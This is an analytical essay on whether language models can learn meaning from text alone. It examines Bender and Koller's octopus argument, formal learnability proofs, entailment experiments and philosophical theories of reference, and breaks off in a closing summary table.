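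Bender accepted part of this in the chat. She wrote that a learner with a "toe hold" somewhere could in principle combine it with the structure of language and get a long way, though she didn't claim this was easy or that such systems existed. If she is right, the thesis remains true in its strict form, because O needed the demonstrations, but it matters much less if a few are enough. The demonstrations may not even matter for the conversation with A. To give advice about a catapult by telegraph, O needs to know how rope, tension and coconuts relate to one another, but it doesn't need to be able to recognise a coconut.

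Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, compares the octopus to early astronomers, who watched lights move across the sky without knowing what moved them. Many theories fitted what they saw. Earth-centred models could do so by adding epicycles, small extra circles in a planet's path, and the best of these models predicted better than Copernicus's first ones. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler theory when other things are equal, can help to pick the better theory. An octopus could likewise consider every possible world that would explain the messages and choose the simplest. Machine learning researchers call such a built-in preference an *inductive bias*, and Guerzhoy thinks the octopus argument doesn't take enough account of it.

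This is a good reply to the claim that learning from form is impossible in principle, but it doesn't show that text is rich enough in practice. Astronomers already knew about objects, distance and motion from everyday life, and O also knows something of the physical world. A text-only model has no such experience. Guerzhoy asks his students how O might use tides to identify the words for them, but he treats this as cheating because it gives O a clue from outside the cable. He then asks whether constants such as π could serve as similar clues. An octopus that knew some geometry might recognise 3.14159 in a message and use it to work out which word means "circle", but a language model starts with no geometry to match the number against.

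Another doubt is whether O can learn what causes what just by listening. Michael notes that observing which things go together doesn't always reveal causes, so O's predictions might go wrong when a rare event, such as a bear attack, becomes relevant. Guerzhoy agrees that being unable to influence what it observes could slow O down, but points out that Kepler relied heavily on data Tycho Brahe had already collected.

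### Unit tests and other concessions

Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks that programmers write to confirm that their code works. A test might read `assertEquals(add(2, 3), 5)`, which means that the function `add`, given 2 and 3, should return 5. The text contains both the input and the expected output.

Bender and Koller concede that a learner might pick up the meaning of Java from such tests, but say the learner's developer would have to equip it to identify and interpret them, which would give it partial grounding. Michael replies that no special equipment is necessary. Once a next-token predictor has read `assertEquals(add(2, 3),` it lowers its loss by working out what `add` returns. Code also contains less obvious clues, such as programmers nearly always using whole numbers within a list's length to pick items from it. A model might use this and other regularities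 to reconstruct arithmetic. Michael cautions that programmers don't choose their test cases at random, so a learner might confuse their habits with the rules of Java.

The paper makes similar concessions for other kinds of data:

| What the learner gets besides plain text | Concession |
|---|---|
| Photographs or other perceptual data | The learner could acquire meaning to the extent that the data represent the speaker's intent |
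| Dialogues that record the listener's gaze or whether the exchange succeeded | The record contains a signal about apt uses of words |
| Reading comprehension questions with answers | A sophisticated enough model might learn some aspects of meaning |
| Sentence pairs with the label "entailed", which marks that the second follows from the first | Depending on one's perspective, the label is a signal that goes beyond pure form |
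| Unit tests | A learner able to interpret them has partial grounding |

The last three rows make the distinction between form and grounding less clear, because all three kinds of data consist of text. If a web page printed the sentence pairs with their labels, a language model would train on them as ordinary text. Bender and Koller could answer that the difference lies in a developer's decision to make the label stand for a relation of meaning, but the characters are the same either way. If labelled pairs can teach a system something about meaning, a web page containing them can too, and the claim that text carries too little information would need an exception for such pages.

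The unit-test objection is a serious problem for the Java case, but it doesn't affect the photograph case. A Java program's output is often text, so a unit test can contain both the program and its output, which is the pair a learner needs. Text can't include a physical object such as a coconut alongside the word for it.

### How children learn language

Bender and Koller give evidence that children need interaction to learn a language, in reply to people who defend language models by saying that children learn just by listening. They cite a remark in a 1976 study that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German. In a later experiment, infants learning English came to distinguish the sounds of Mandarin after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not after exposure to Mandarin on television or radio.

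They put most weight on *joint attention*, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a word from someone who was attending to an object with them, but not from a speaker behind a screen. Toddlers whose caregivers named whatever the child was already looking at had larger vocabularies. Babies who followed an adult's gaze more at 10 or 11 months understood more words seven or eight months later. The last two findings are correlations, so they don't prove that joint attention caused the differences in vocabulary, but together the findings support the authors' response to the claim about children.

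The paper then concludes that, since children don't learn meaning from form alone, "we should not expect machines to do so either". This is a much weaker inference. Television provides pictures as well as speech, so children who learn nothing from it fail despite having perceptual data, which the paper says could teach a machine some meaning. The Mandarin experiment supports the inference even less, because it tested whether infants could tell sounds apart, and sounds are form. The broadcasts contained the sounds that the infants failed to learn, so their failure cannot show that the information was absent.

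Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, doubts that a learner has to follow the human route. His October 2020 essay, *Is it possible for language models to achieve language understanding?*, concluded that "we have no reason to think that language models cannot", according to *Chris Potts*, a Luohan Academy interview from about two and a half years later. His reply in that interview to a newspaper article by Noam Chomsky and two colleagues also applies here. He said that a model may learn differently from a person, but "nobody has shown me that the end state couldn't be the same qualitatively".

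Potts's reply puts the burden of proof on those who say that a model can't learn to understand language from text alone, which is reasonable because theirs is the stronger claim. It doesn't show that a text-only model has learned to do so. He was optimistic in the interview partly because models were by then learning from human preferences and from contextual and sensory information, which the octopus never receives.

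### Infinitely many replies

O might learn to keep producing replies that seem meaningful even if it never learns meaning. Bender and Koller answer that people constantly have new things to say about their changing lives, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. They concede that memorising might earn high scores on tests that don't demand perfection.

The argument works against a learner that only stores replies, but a finite set of rules can cover infinitely many cases. Memorising the answer to every addition problem would take an endless list, whereas column addition needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. Guerzhoy cites language models' success at adding whole numbers as evidence against the octopus paper's claim that simple arithmetic is beyond any pure language model.

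Bender and Koller could fairly reply that arithmetic is a small, closed system, while A may write about anything. But knowing meanings and memorising replies still aren't O's only options, because it might learn patterns in the messages that are general enough to handle new ones. To rule this out, they would have to show that the patterns in text aren't rich enough, which is the disputed claim about information again. Michael reads them as saying that O needs understanding to generalise correctly. On that reading, a good test would limit what the learner sees in training and then check how it handles unfamiliar cases.

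The claim about behaviour is also hard to test because Bender and Koller say a form-only system would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test" without saying how sensitive. A system that passes a hundred tests could still fail the next one. Michael recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test designed to require common sense. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, what to conclude if a statistical system passed. She said the challenge would then not be "the test we thought it was". Michael thinks she turned out to be right, because researchers later found flaws that made the challenge easier than its designers had hoped. But a critic who gave that answer whenever a system passed a test would be ignoring all evidence.

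Failures are hard to interpret too. O trains by predicting B's replies, and A then tests it on the same task. GPT-2 trained by predicting web pages, which contain jokes, fiction and mistakes, but its testers wanted good advice. Michael describes an experiment in which BERT's top two choices to fill the gap in "A robin is not a ____" were "robin" and "bird". BERT's training rewards likely words rather than true statements, so the result may not show ignorance about robins.

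Michael nevertheless ends up sympathetic to the paper. He argues that a language model has no reason to separate facts from what encyclopedias report, what schools teach or what most people believe, and that users who want facts must define that target themselves. This is different from Bender and Koller's point about meaning, though he considers it another way of making the same point. They separated what a speaker intends from what is true, and a system could recover every writer's intent and still not identify which writers were right.

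One passage in the paper shows how the claim about learning can be kept even if a prediction about behaviour fails. Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without any matching sentences. Bender and Koller write that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on matching sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. That would keep the claim about learning only by dropping the bridging premise for translation, and a critic could then drop it for catapults and bears as well.

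## What can be proved about learning meaning from text

The octopus dispute depends on how much information text carries about what it describes. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalizes part of this question. It starts from Bender and Koller's concession about unit tests, which state, usually correctly, that two expressions have the same value. Ordinary sentences such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" can do this too.

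### Learning by asking what is equal

Such statements appear haphazardly in real text. To find the most a learner could ever learn from them, the paper gives it an *assertion oracle*, which correctly answers any question of the form "Do these two expressions have the same value in this context?" The context is the text on either side of the expression. In `2+6+4`, for instance, `2+6` has `+4` on its right.

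The learner's task is to *emulate* the language's meanings, in two stages. First, for each expression, it makes a finite number of queries and stores a representation. Then, given two representations and a context, it must determine without further queries whether the expressions have the same value in that context. Emulation succeeds only if the learner's answer is correct for every pair of expressions in every context where both are valid. The same procedure must also work for every language in the family under study.

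### Why sums can be learned

A language is *strongly transparent* if each expression has the same value wherever it can appear. Sums of whole numbers are an example, since `2+6` has the value 8 whether it stands alone or comes before `+4`.

Suppose the learner doesn't know what any of the digits mean. To represent `2+6`, it goes through all strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries the oracle on whether each has the same value as `2+6`. The oracle returns no for `0`, `1` and so on until the learner reaches `8`. The learner then stores the position of `8` in the list. A search starting from `3+5` stops at the same position, which shows that the two sums are equal. The search always ends, because the list eventually reaches the original expression. One stored number per expression is enough, since no context changes the value.

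Merrill and colleagues proved that this method works for every strongly transparent language, and that a variant of it recovers other relations, such as entailment. This counts against the claim that a learner has "a priori no way to learn meaning" from form, at least if assertions count as form. But the learner knows only that `2+6`, `3+5` and `8` are equivalent, and nothing connects them to eight coconuts. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is a link to things in the world, a system without grounding lacks it. Emulation requires only the relations between meanings, and whether learning those relations counts as learning meaning depends on one's theory of meaning.

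### Why a hidden number defeats the learner

Variables break strong transparency. In Python, `x + 6` is 8 after `x = 2` and 9 after `x = 3`. Some languages with this feature are still learnable, so the negative result needed a specific counterexample. The paper uses a family of languages whose programs look like this:

```
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Here `n` is an ordinary number that varies from program to program. `M` has one value throughout a language, either a whole number or infinity, and the learner doesn't know which. Other programs in the language end with `print(True)` instead. The learner has to work out when `leq()` has the same value as `True`.

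Suppose the learner asks about `n` = 1, 10 and 1,000, and the oracle answers "equal" each time. These answers are consistent with both an infinite `M` and `M` = 1,001. The two possibilities differ when `n` is 1,001, because 1,001 is less than infinity but not less than itself. The learner has stored the same representations in both cases, so it will give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. If it also asks about 1,001, the same problem arises with `M` = 1,002. Every learner has to stop asking eventually, so none can emulate the whole family.

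The result depends on requiring the learner to be right in every one of infinitely many cases. If `n` can't exceed a million, the learner can find the cut-off in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. It would be right about every program anyone is likely to write, but would still fail the paper's definition. Merrill and colleagues left an error-tolerant version of emulation to future work.

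The theorem also doesn't show that contact with the world would solve the problem. Running one of these programs reveals whether `leq()` is true for one value of `n`, which is the same information the oracle gives. A person who could run the programs all day but never look up `M` would be stuck in the same way. Access to the programs' behaviour, which Bender and Koller argued a learner of Java lacks, therefore wouldn't help here. The difficulty is generalising from finite evidence, which grounded learners also have to do.

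The paper sketches an English version, in which someone says "There is a number" and that another number "is less than it", but never says what "it" is. The paper proves nothing about natural languages, though its authors expect a similar result to hold because English is more complicated than their programs. That is plausible for perfect emulation, but people probably don't meet that standard either. Real text also contains evidence that the oracle leaves out. For example, a programmer who uses `M` normally writes its value somewhere in the code.

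But real text has many authors who disagree. If the oracle said yes whenever at least one author considered two expressions equal, a learner might not be able to work out what the expressions mean, even with unlimited questions.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes the 2021 paper as the formal version of Bender and Koller's argument. If so, the formal version is more favourable to text than the original, because half of it is a proof that some languages can be learned.

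### Trained models on both kinds of language

Any corpus gives a model less information than the oracle does, so the positive theorem doesn't guarantee that a real language model will learn even a transparent language. Wu, Merrill and colleagues tested this in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), using an invented language of logical expressions built from T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not". They trained a model with the same architecture as the smallest GPT-2 on about 819 million equations such as `(T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F)`, where both sides are false. No equation had T or F alone on either side, so the corpus never directly stated the value of an expression.

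A probe then judged from the model's representations whether two new expressions had the same truth value. It was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 49.9% for an untrained network of the same design. This accuracy depended on odd features of the training data. When the corpus contained equations in one direction only, the probe did no better than chance. Adding trivial equations, in which an expression equals itself, raised accuracy to 92.7%, and adding reversed copies as well raised it to 98.8%. People rarely write that a thing equals itself, so it is unclear how well this result applies to ordinary text.

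Next, the researchers kept the same expressions but changed their meanings, so that "not T" in one part of an expression could make T count as false elsewhere. The probe's accuracy fell to 79.9%. A second model, with a design related to BERT's, fell further. It scored 95.4% when evaluating expressions directly in the original language and 50.4% in the altered one. Dependence on context made the language harder to learn, but only the second model failed completely.

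English has this kind of dependence too. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" refer to the same man, but "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while the same sentence about Clark Kent is false. Wu and colleagues tested the largest GPT-2 and BERT models on similar pairs, such as wanting to meet Yuri Gagarin and wanting to meet the first person in space. They combined clauses so that a probe couldn't succeed by spotting the verb "wants". The probes scored 50.4% and 51.0%, about chance. These results are weak evidence about current systems, because both models are old and a probe can fail even when the information is present.

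### Entailment from what speakers leave unsaid

Assertions are only one source of evidence about meaning. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) looked for evidence in how people choose which sentences to put next to each other. One sentence *entails* another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. They define an ideal language model as one that gives every text exactly the probability with which people produce it.

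Their simplest case assumes speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. For example, suppose a speaker is equally likely to believe that John has no cats, one cat or two. At each step the speaker either stops or says "John has at least one cat" or "John has at least two cats", choosing with equal probability among the options consistent with the speaker's belief.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
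|---|---|---|
| At least two | At least one | 0.037 |
| At least two | At least two | 0.037 |
| At least one | At least two | 0.037 |
| At least one | At least one | 0.120 |

After saying that John has at least two cats, the speaker is as likely to say that John has at least one as to repeat the first sentence, because both must be true. After saying that John has at least one cat, the speaker is less likely to say that John has at least two than to repeat the first sentence, because John may have only one. In general, for these speakers, *x* entails *y* exactly when *p(xy)* = *p(xx)*, where *p(xy)* is the probability of saying *x* and then *y*.

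Real people don't choose true sentences at random. The paper's main theorem assumes *Gricean* speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people try to be informative without saying more than they need to. These speakers prefer sentences that add information and avoid costly ones, such as long ones. Someone who has just said "I have two cats" has little reason to add "I have a cat". But a sentence can also be unlikely because it is long or false, so the test uses repetition as a baseline:

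score(*x*, *y*) = log [*p(xy)* / *p(x$)*] − log [*p(yy)* / *p(y$)*]

The dollar sign marks the end of the text. The first ratio compares adding *y* after *x* with stopping there. The second makes the same comparison after *y* itself, where repeating *y* is completely redundant. Suppose speakers stop after *x* 1,000 times for every time they add *y*, and stop after *y* 1,000 times for every time they repeat it. The score is then zero, meaning *y* is as redundant after *x* as after itself. For Gricean speakers, the score is always zero when *x* entails *y*. The reverse, that a score of zero means entailment, has an exception. The researchers noted in an erratum that two sentences that nearly contradict each other can also score close to zero.

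Merrill and colleagues calculated that estimating these probabilities by counting sentences would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, if the sentences were four words long, and about 10¹⁷ if they were ten words long. A language model can estimate probabilities for sentences it has never seen, but training does little to make its estimates of *p(yy)* accurate, since people seldom write the same sentence twice in a row.

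The paper also has a more general theorem that doesn't require Gricean speakers. A relation such as entailment is recoverable from text probabilities if any two languages that differ in that relation also differ in the probability of some text. The authors think any reasonable account of speakers meets this condition, because meaning influences what people say. But the condition requires more than that, since every difference in entailment has to change the probability of some text. A critic who thinks text carries too little information could deny that this happens. The theorem also gives no method for recovering the relation and doesn't guarantee that a computer could do it.

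### The test on real models and corpora

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried the test on language models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using four large collections of sentence pairs labeled for entailment. The theory predicted lower scores for entailed pairs, but their scores tended to be higher. Reversing the test separated entailed pairs from the others better than chance, though far from perfectly. The reversed test generally worked better with models that were better at predicting text. For sentences built around "and" and "or", the original direction worked better.

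The likely reason is that people are more redundant than Gricean speakers. The researchers searched several collections of text for sentences that followed logically from the five before them. They found rates from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. Speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce at most a few such sentences in 100,000. About 44% of the examples they examined were repetitions, often for emphasis, and 36% were summaries or conclusions. One restaurant reviewer complained that a beer had come with a lemon in it, then added that it was not an orange but a lemon.

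These results count against the assumption about speakers, but they support the broader idea that sentence probabilities carry some information about entailment. The support is modest, because the researchers reversed the test after seeing the results. Word repetition may also explain part of the effect, since a sentence that follows from another often reuses its words, and language models readily predict repeated words. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors in the models' probabilities could have caused the reversal.

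### What a single utterance leaves out

A more recent proof drops the demand for perfection and concerns what a speaker intends, which is closer to Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, split a listener's uncertainty into two parts:

H(*M* | *U*) = H(*M* | *U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C* | *U*)

In this formula, *M* is the intended meaning, *U* the utterance and *C* the context. The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the utterance alone. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when the context is also known, and the second is the uncertainty that the context removes.

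Mandarin speakers often drop pronouns, so a question about chewing gum may not specify whose gum it is. If "you" and "she" are equally likely, the utterance leaves one bit of uncertainty, the equivalent of one yes-or-no question. Someone at the table may know the answer from the situation, which then supplies the missing bit and leaves no uncertainty. A listener with only the words can only guess. Cheng and Cotterell use this uncertainty and the number of possible meanings to derive an upper limit on how often any system can recover the meaning. A similar limit holds for meanings such as colours, where a close answer counts as correct.

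A test of the first ceiling used about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which lacked a pronoun. The ceiling was about 93%. A simple rule that copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I" scored 85%. Language models with up to 14 billion parameters did only slightly better, and so did models also trained on images.

The ceiling applies however a system learned the language. A native Mandarin speaker who saw a single subtitle line would face it too. It therefore limits what anyone can recover from an isolated utterance, and doesn't show that text is a poor source for learning meaning. Cheng and Cotterell also count the earlier conversation as context, but a chatbot usually has that in its prompt, and the octopus had all of A's previous messages. Neither receives the part of the context that nobody puts into words, such as who the speaker is looking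 at.

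## Theories on which words can have meaning without perception

A learner that knows `2+6` and `8` are equivalent, but not what eight coconuts are, has learned a relation between expressions. Whether it has also learned meaning depends on the theory of meaning. On some theories, people can use a word meaningfully without perceiving what it stands for. *Conceptual-role semantics* holds that a word's meaning consists of the relations between its concept and other concepts. *Externalism* about reference holds that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head, such as how a community has used it. Either theory might apply to a text-only model, for different reasons.

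### Meaning as a place in a web of concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argued that meaning comes from conceptual role. They started with words such as "justice", which have no object anyone could point to. They also noted that people can reason about a king of San Francisco, who doesn't exist, and that a treaty stays valid even if someone destroys the paper it's written on.

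They argued that even "postage stamp" gets little of its meaning from actual stamps. A country could make its stamps from clear glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance, but people can recognise them as stamps because they know that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter, and the letter gets delivered. When credit cards were introduced, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

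The argument has four steps:

1. A word's meaning consists largely of the relations between its concept and other concepts.
2. People use their concepts when they write, so text carries evidence of these relations.
3. A network that learns to predict text can develop internal states that are related to one another in similar ways.
4. Therefore a text-only model can acquire much of what words mean.

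Piantadosi and Hill treat the third step as an empirical question and think that models' success at tasks that depend on relations between concepts partly confirms it. They compare the learner to a physicist who works out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced those movements. Like Guerzhoy's comparison with early astronomers, their comparison shows that data can reveal a hidden cause, but not that text reveals enough about human concepts.

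The theory works best for a term like "prime number". A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Primes can't be seen or touched, and a system that always drew the right conclusions about them, such as ruling out 91 because it is 7 × 13, would arguably have the whole concept. "Justice" is harder because, although its links to fairness, law and punishment all appear in text, someone could argue that the experience of unfair treatment is also part of the concept. "Quark" falls in between. Nobody has seen a quark, so seeing one can't be a requirement for using the word. But physicists test their theory of quarks against detector readings, while a text-only model, like most people who use the word, gets only written reports of them.

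These examples are weaker against Bender and Koller than Piantadosi and Hill suggest. They accuse the octopus paper of assuming that reference is the key to meaning, but its definition relies on communicative intents, which can be about abstract things, so "justice" is not a counterexample. Piantadosi and Hill address intent separately, arguing that if a model's internal states have conceptual roles and cause its output, the output expresses an intended meaning. They also thought that large models probably do some implicit planning, although this was largely conjecture in 2022.

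### One web, more than one world

The philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment is the classic problem for the idea that relations between concepts settle what words refer to. Twin Earth is like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ, which looks and behaves just like water. Before either planet has chemistry, people on both draw the same inferences with the word "water", but the word refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023, *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*). Since the inferences are the same, they can't by themselves determine which liquid the word refers to.

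How much this matters depends on the word. If someone replaced every number with a different object and kept all the arithmetical relations, mathematicians would lose nothing they care about. The objection therefore doesn't affect "prime number", but it does affect "water" if reference is part of its meaning. Piantadosi and Hill call reference an optional part of a concept's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others. This position is sensible but hard to reconcile with their stronger claim that having the right relations allows someone to determine the reference.

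The ambiguity may be harmless for a system that only exchanges text. If two worlds would always produce the same text, no written question could reveal that a model fails to distinguish them. A model can make mistakes when two worlds fit its training text equally well but would produce different text later, which is again the problem of generalising from finite evidence.

Another objection is that no two people have quite the same web. Xie and Alanwar cite a study of 100 people that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin". If a word's meaning is its entire conceptual role, many of these people don't mean the same thing by it. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that meaning comes in degrees. They note that "water" already meant something before chemists discovered its composition, and that the discovery enriched the concept. This reply is plausible,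 but it changes the question from whether a model has meaning to how similar its concepts are to ours, and the theory doesn't specify how similar they must be.

Some philosophers who also explain meaning through inference require more than the right pattern of inferences. Robert Brandom, for example, treats an assertion as a commitment. Someone who claims that a tree is a beech is also committed to its not being an elm, and other people can ask for reasons and hold the speaker to the claim. On this view, a system that isn't answerable for its sentences doesn't assert anything with them. Rhee agrees that language models don't take responsibility for what they say. But Rhee also lists answering questions and accepting corrections among the public signs people use to judge that someone else is referring to something, and a chatbot can do both.

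How strong this objection is depends on what accountability involves. If accountability means keeping claims consistent and revising them when someone gives a good reason, researchers can measure how well a model does this. But if it means having something to lose, or a standing that other people grant, a model could answer every question correctly and still lack it.

### How a name gets its reference

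Externalists argue that speakers can refer to things they know little about. Many English speakers know that elms and beeches are trees but can't tell one from the other. If such a speaker points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false because the tree is not a beech, so the speaker's word "beech" must refer to beeches. According to Putnam, it does so because ordinary speakers defer to experts who can tell the trees apart.

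The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. In his account, someone gives a person a name, and others pass it on in a chain that can last for centuries. Mandelkern and Linzen give the example of Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, but the name he uses still refers to Peano because the chain of people who passed it on leads back to Peano.

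Applied to language models, the argument runs as follows:

1. The history of a word's use in a community determines what it refers to. A speaker needs no particular knowledge or experience of the thing.
2. A language model's training text consists of words with such histories.
3. The model belongs to the community in the sense that matters.
4. Therefore the words it produces refer to things in the world.

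Mandelkern and Linzen defend the first two steps but leave the third open. They mainly reject an influential argument that models' words can't refer because models receive only form, and form can't determine reference. The form a model receives comes with a history that can connect its words to the world, even if the model has no access to it. By contrast, if ants happened to trace Luke's sentence in the sand, the marks would have no such history and wouldn't refer to anyone.

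To support the third step, they describe Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" as well as sentences about Peano. Most people would probably accept that Izzy's words refer. This is good evidence that a speaker doesn't need to perceive things to refer to them. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is human and presumably wants to get out. Critics can accept that his words refer but attribute this to his wants and intentions.

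### Whether a name needs an intention behind it

As Ostertag (2025) points out in *Language Models and Externalism*, Kripke's own account requires a person who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If language models can't have this intention, the chain of speakers that connects a name to its referent doesn't extend to them.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that reference requires at most an implicit intention to use a word as others do. It can't require an intention to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs. Suppose Luke intends "Peano" to refer to whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel proved that, but Luke's word still refers to Peano. Nor can reference require explicit thoughts about speech communities, because young children use names successfully without them. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim that models have the implicit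 intention, but they warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

Ostertag also argues that history alone doesn't determine reference even for humans. A theory of reference should explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Whenever people used the word around H₂O, oxygen was there too, so both belong to the word's history. Appealing to experts doesn't settle it, because chemists use "water" differently depending on the experiment. An experiment that is sensitive to isotopes (forms of an element with different masses) may require a more specific kind of water than a warm bath does.

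This is a good objection to the claim that causal history is enough. But an externalist can count the intentions of the people who first used the word as part of its history. Those people meant the liquid rather than one of its ingredients, and later users might inherit that meaning. This leaves open whether something with no intentions of its own can inherit it.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that words can have meaning without perception. If a page about Shakespeare falls into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare, although the machine intends nothing. They call this *derivative* reference, because it depends on the original author's reference to Shakespeare. They use *bibliotechnism* for the view, which draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's work, that language models are technologies for passing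 on what people have written, like libraries or printing presses.

The difficulty is that language models produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald compare two simpler programs to explain how such sentences could still have derivative meaning. One copies single words at random from its training text. Each word still refers, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing because the words were combined by accident. The other program takes the same sentence, written by a person, and replaces the name to produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The result is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

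They think language models are closer to the name-swapping program. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. If so, a model's new sentences inherit both the references of their words and what makes those words intelligible together. Even a photocopier can produce meaningful output, so such output doesn't imply understanding or ability.

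### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the library view. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but the training data probably never uses it for him, so there is no earlier use to copy. A model that draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts would be a purer case. Lederman and Mahowald assumed that models could do this and did not test it systematically.

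Perhaps people's intentions supply the missing reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people who might play this role:

| Whose intentions | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People who rate the model's answers | Models without such training can probably do the task too |
| The model's developers | A team might build the same model only to measure the probability of sentences |
| The user who writes the prompt | A random process could generate the same prompt |
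| The reader | A reader can also find meaning in a sentence that the wind makes in sand |

They consider the reader the most promising option. Alternatively, "Marion Starlight" may just abbreviate the description around it, whose words already have histories. That explains how the name could pick out Robespierre, but speakers normally introduce abbreviations on purpose, so the question of intention comes up again.

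Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model might have intentions after all. They appeal to *interpretationism*, which holds roughly that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them gives a simple and accurate explanation of its behaviour. We can predict an apple's fall better from gravity than from a desire to fall. But if we suppose that GPT-4 intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, we can predict how it will answer further questions about her. Anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should therefore treat such cases as some evidence that models have intentions. The conclusion is modest, since Lederman and Mahowald also credit rabbits and spiders with beliefs and desires.

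The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further, calling ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans" in their "Whole Hog Thesis", which *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes and criticises. On this view, ChatGPT knows, believes, desires and wonders about things, and means what it says. They argue that observers make sense of chatbots by attributing a whole set of attitudes and abilities together, and that traditional theories of mind and language contain human-centred assumptions.

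The second point is fair, and *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* agrees with it. But the claim "on par with humans" needs much more support than the success of particular explanations. A person's beliefs help predict what they will do across years and very different situations. If a chatbot contradicts itself when the user rephrases a question, attributing a stable belief to it predicts less. A defender of the thesis would have to show that attributing beliefs predicts behavior about as widely for chatbots as for people, or explain why the difference doesn't matter.

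### The internalist rejoinder

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy (2024) reject the externalist account for people as well as machines. They are *internalists*, who explain meaning by what goes on in a speaker's mind. On their view, a word is more like an instruction to the brain's systems for thought and planning than a label for a thing, and people can communicate because their individual languages overlap enough.

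Their most persuasive objection is that names and words for natural kinds, such as "Peano" and "water", are a small part of language. It is hard to say what object the history of "democracy" or "love" could lead back to. Words like "here" depend on where the speaker is, and it is unclear what place a language model's "here" would refer to. "Us" and "them" depend on whom the speaker has in mind. Even if externalism is right about "Peano", it therefore can't explain most of what a model writes.

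Baggio and Murphy also claim that neither language models nor their words can refer, because models lack the mental structures that connect human language to the world. They treat it as obvious that models can't form communicative intentions. This is a much stronger claim, and the examples about "love" and "here" don't establish it. An internalist theory makes meaning depend on what is inside a system, so whether a language model's words have meaning should depend on what researchers find inside the model.

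Baggio and Murphy also see a problem with denying that a model's output is connected to the world at all. If "electron" in an AI summary of a physics paper has nothing to do with electrons, nobody can say that the summary is false. They suggest that the summary can be *about* electrons, in the sense that it has the same subject matter as a human text with the same words, without the model referring to electrons. On this view, people can still check whether the output is true without making any claim about the model's mind.

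### Looking at the representations first

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that researchers should study models' representations and algorithms before deciding whether models can help explain human language understanding. Two common reasons for thinking they can't are that they lack symbolic structure and that they lack grounding, and she argues that recent evidence undermines the assumptions behind both. She concludes only that it is premature to rule models out, not that they understand language.

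Her approach suits conceptual-role semantics particularly well. Piantadosi and Hill hold that nobody can tell what a system means from its architecture, training data or objective, because none of these shows how its internal states relate to one another. Internal evidence could also count for or against Baggio and Murphy's claim that models lack the necessary structures. It could help show whether a model meets the thin intention condition too, if philosophers agreed on what such an intention would look like inside a network. But it can't show whether a word inherits its reference from history, because that history is outside the model.

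### What the theories imply for models

| Theory | Text-only model | Model that also receives images | Limit on what the model can do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual role | Has meaning to the extent that its internal relations match human ones | Can have richer concepts, which include appearance | Only where important relations are missing or wrong |
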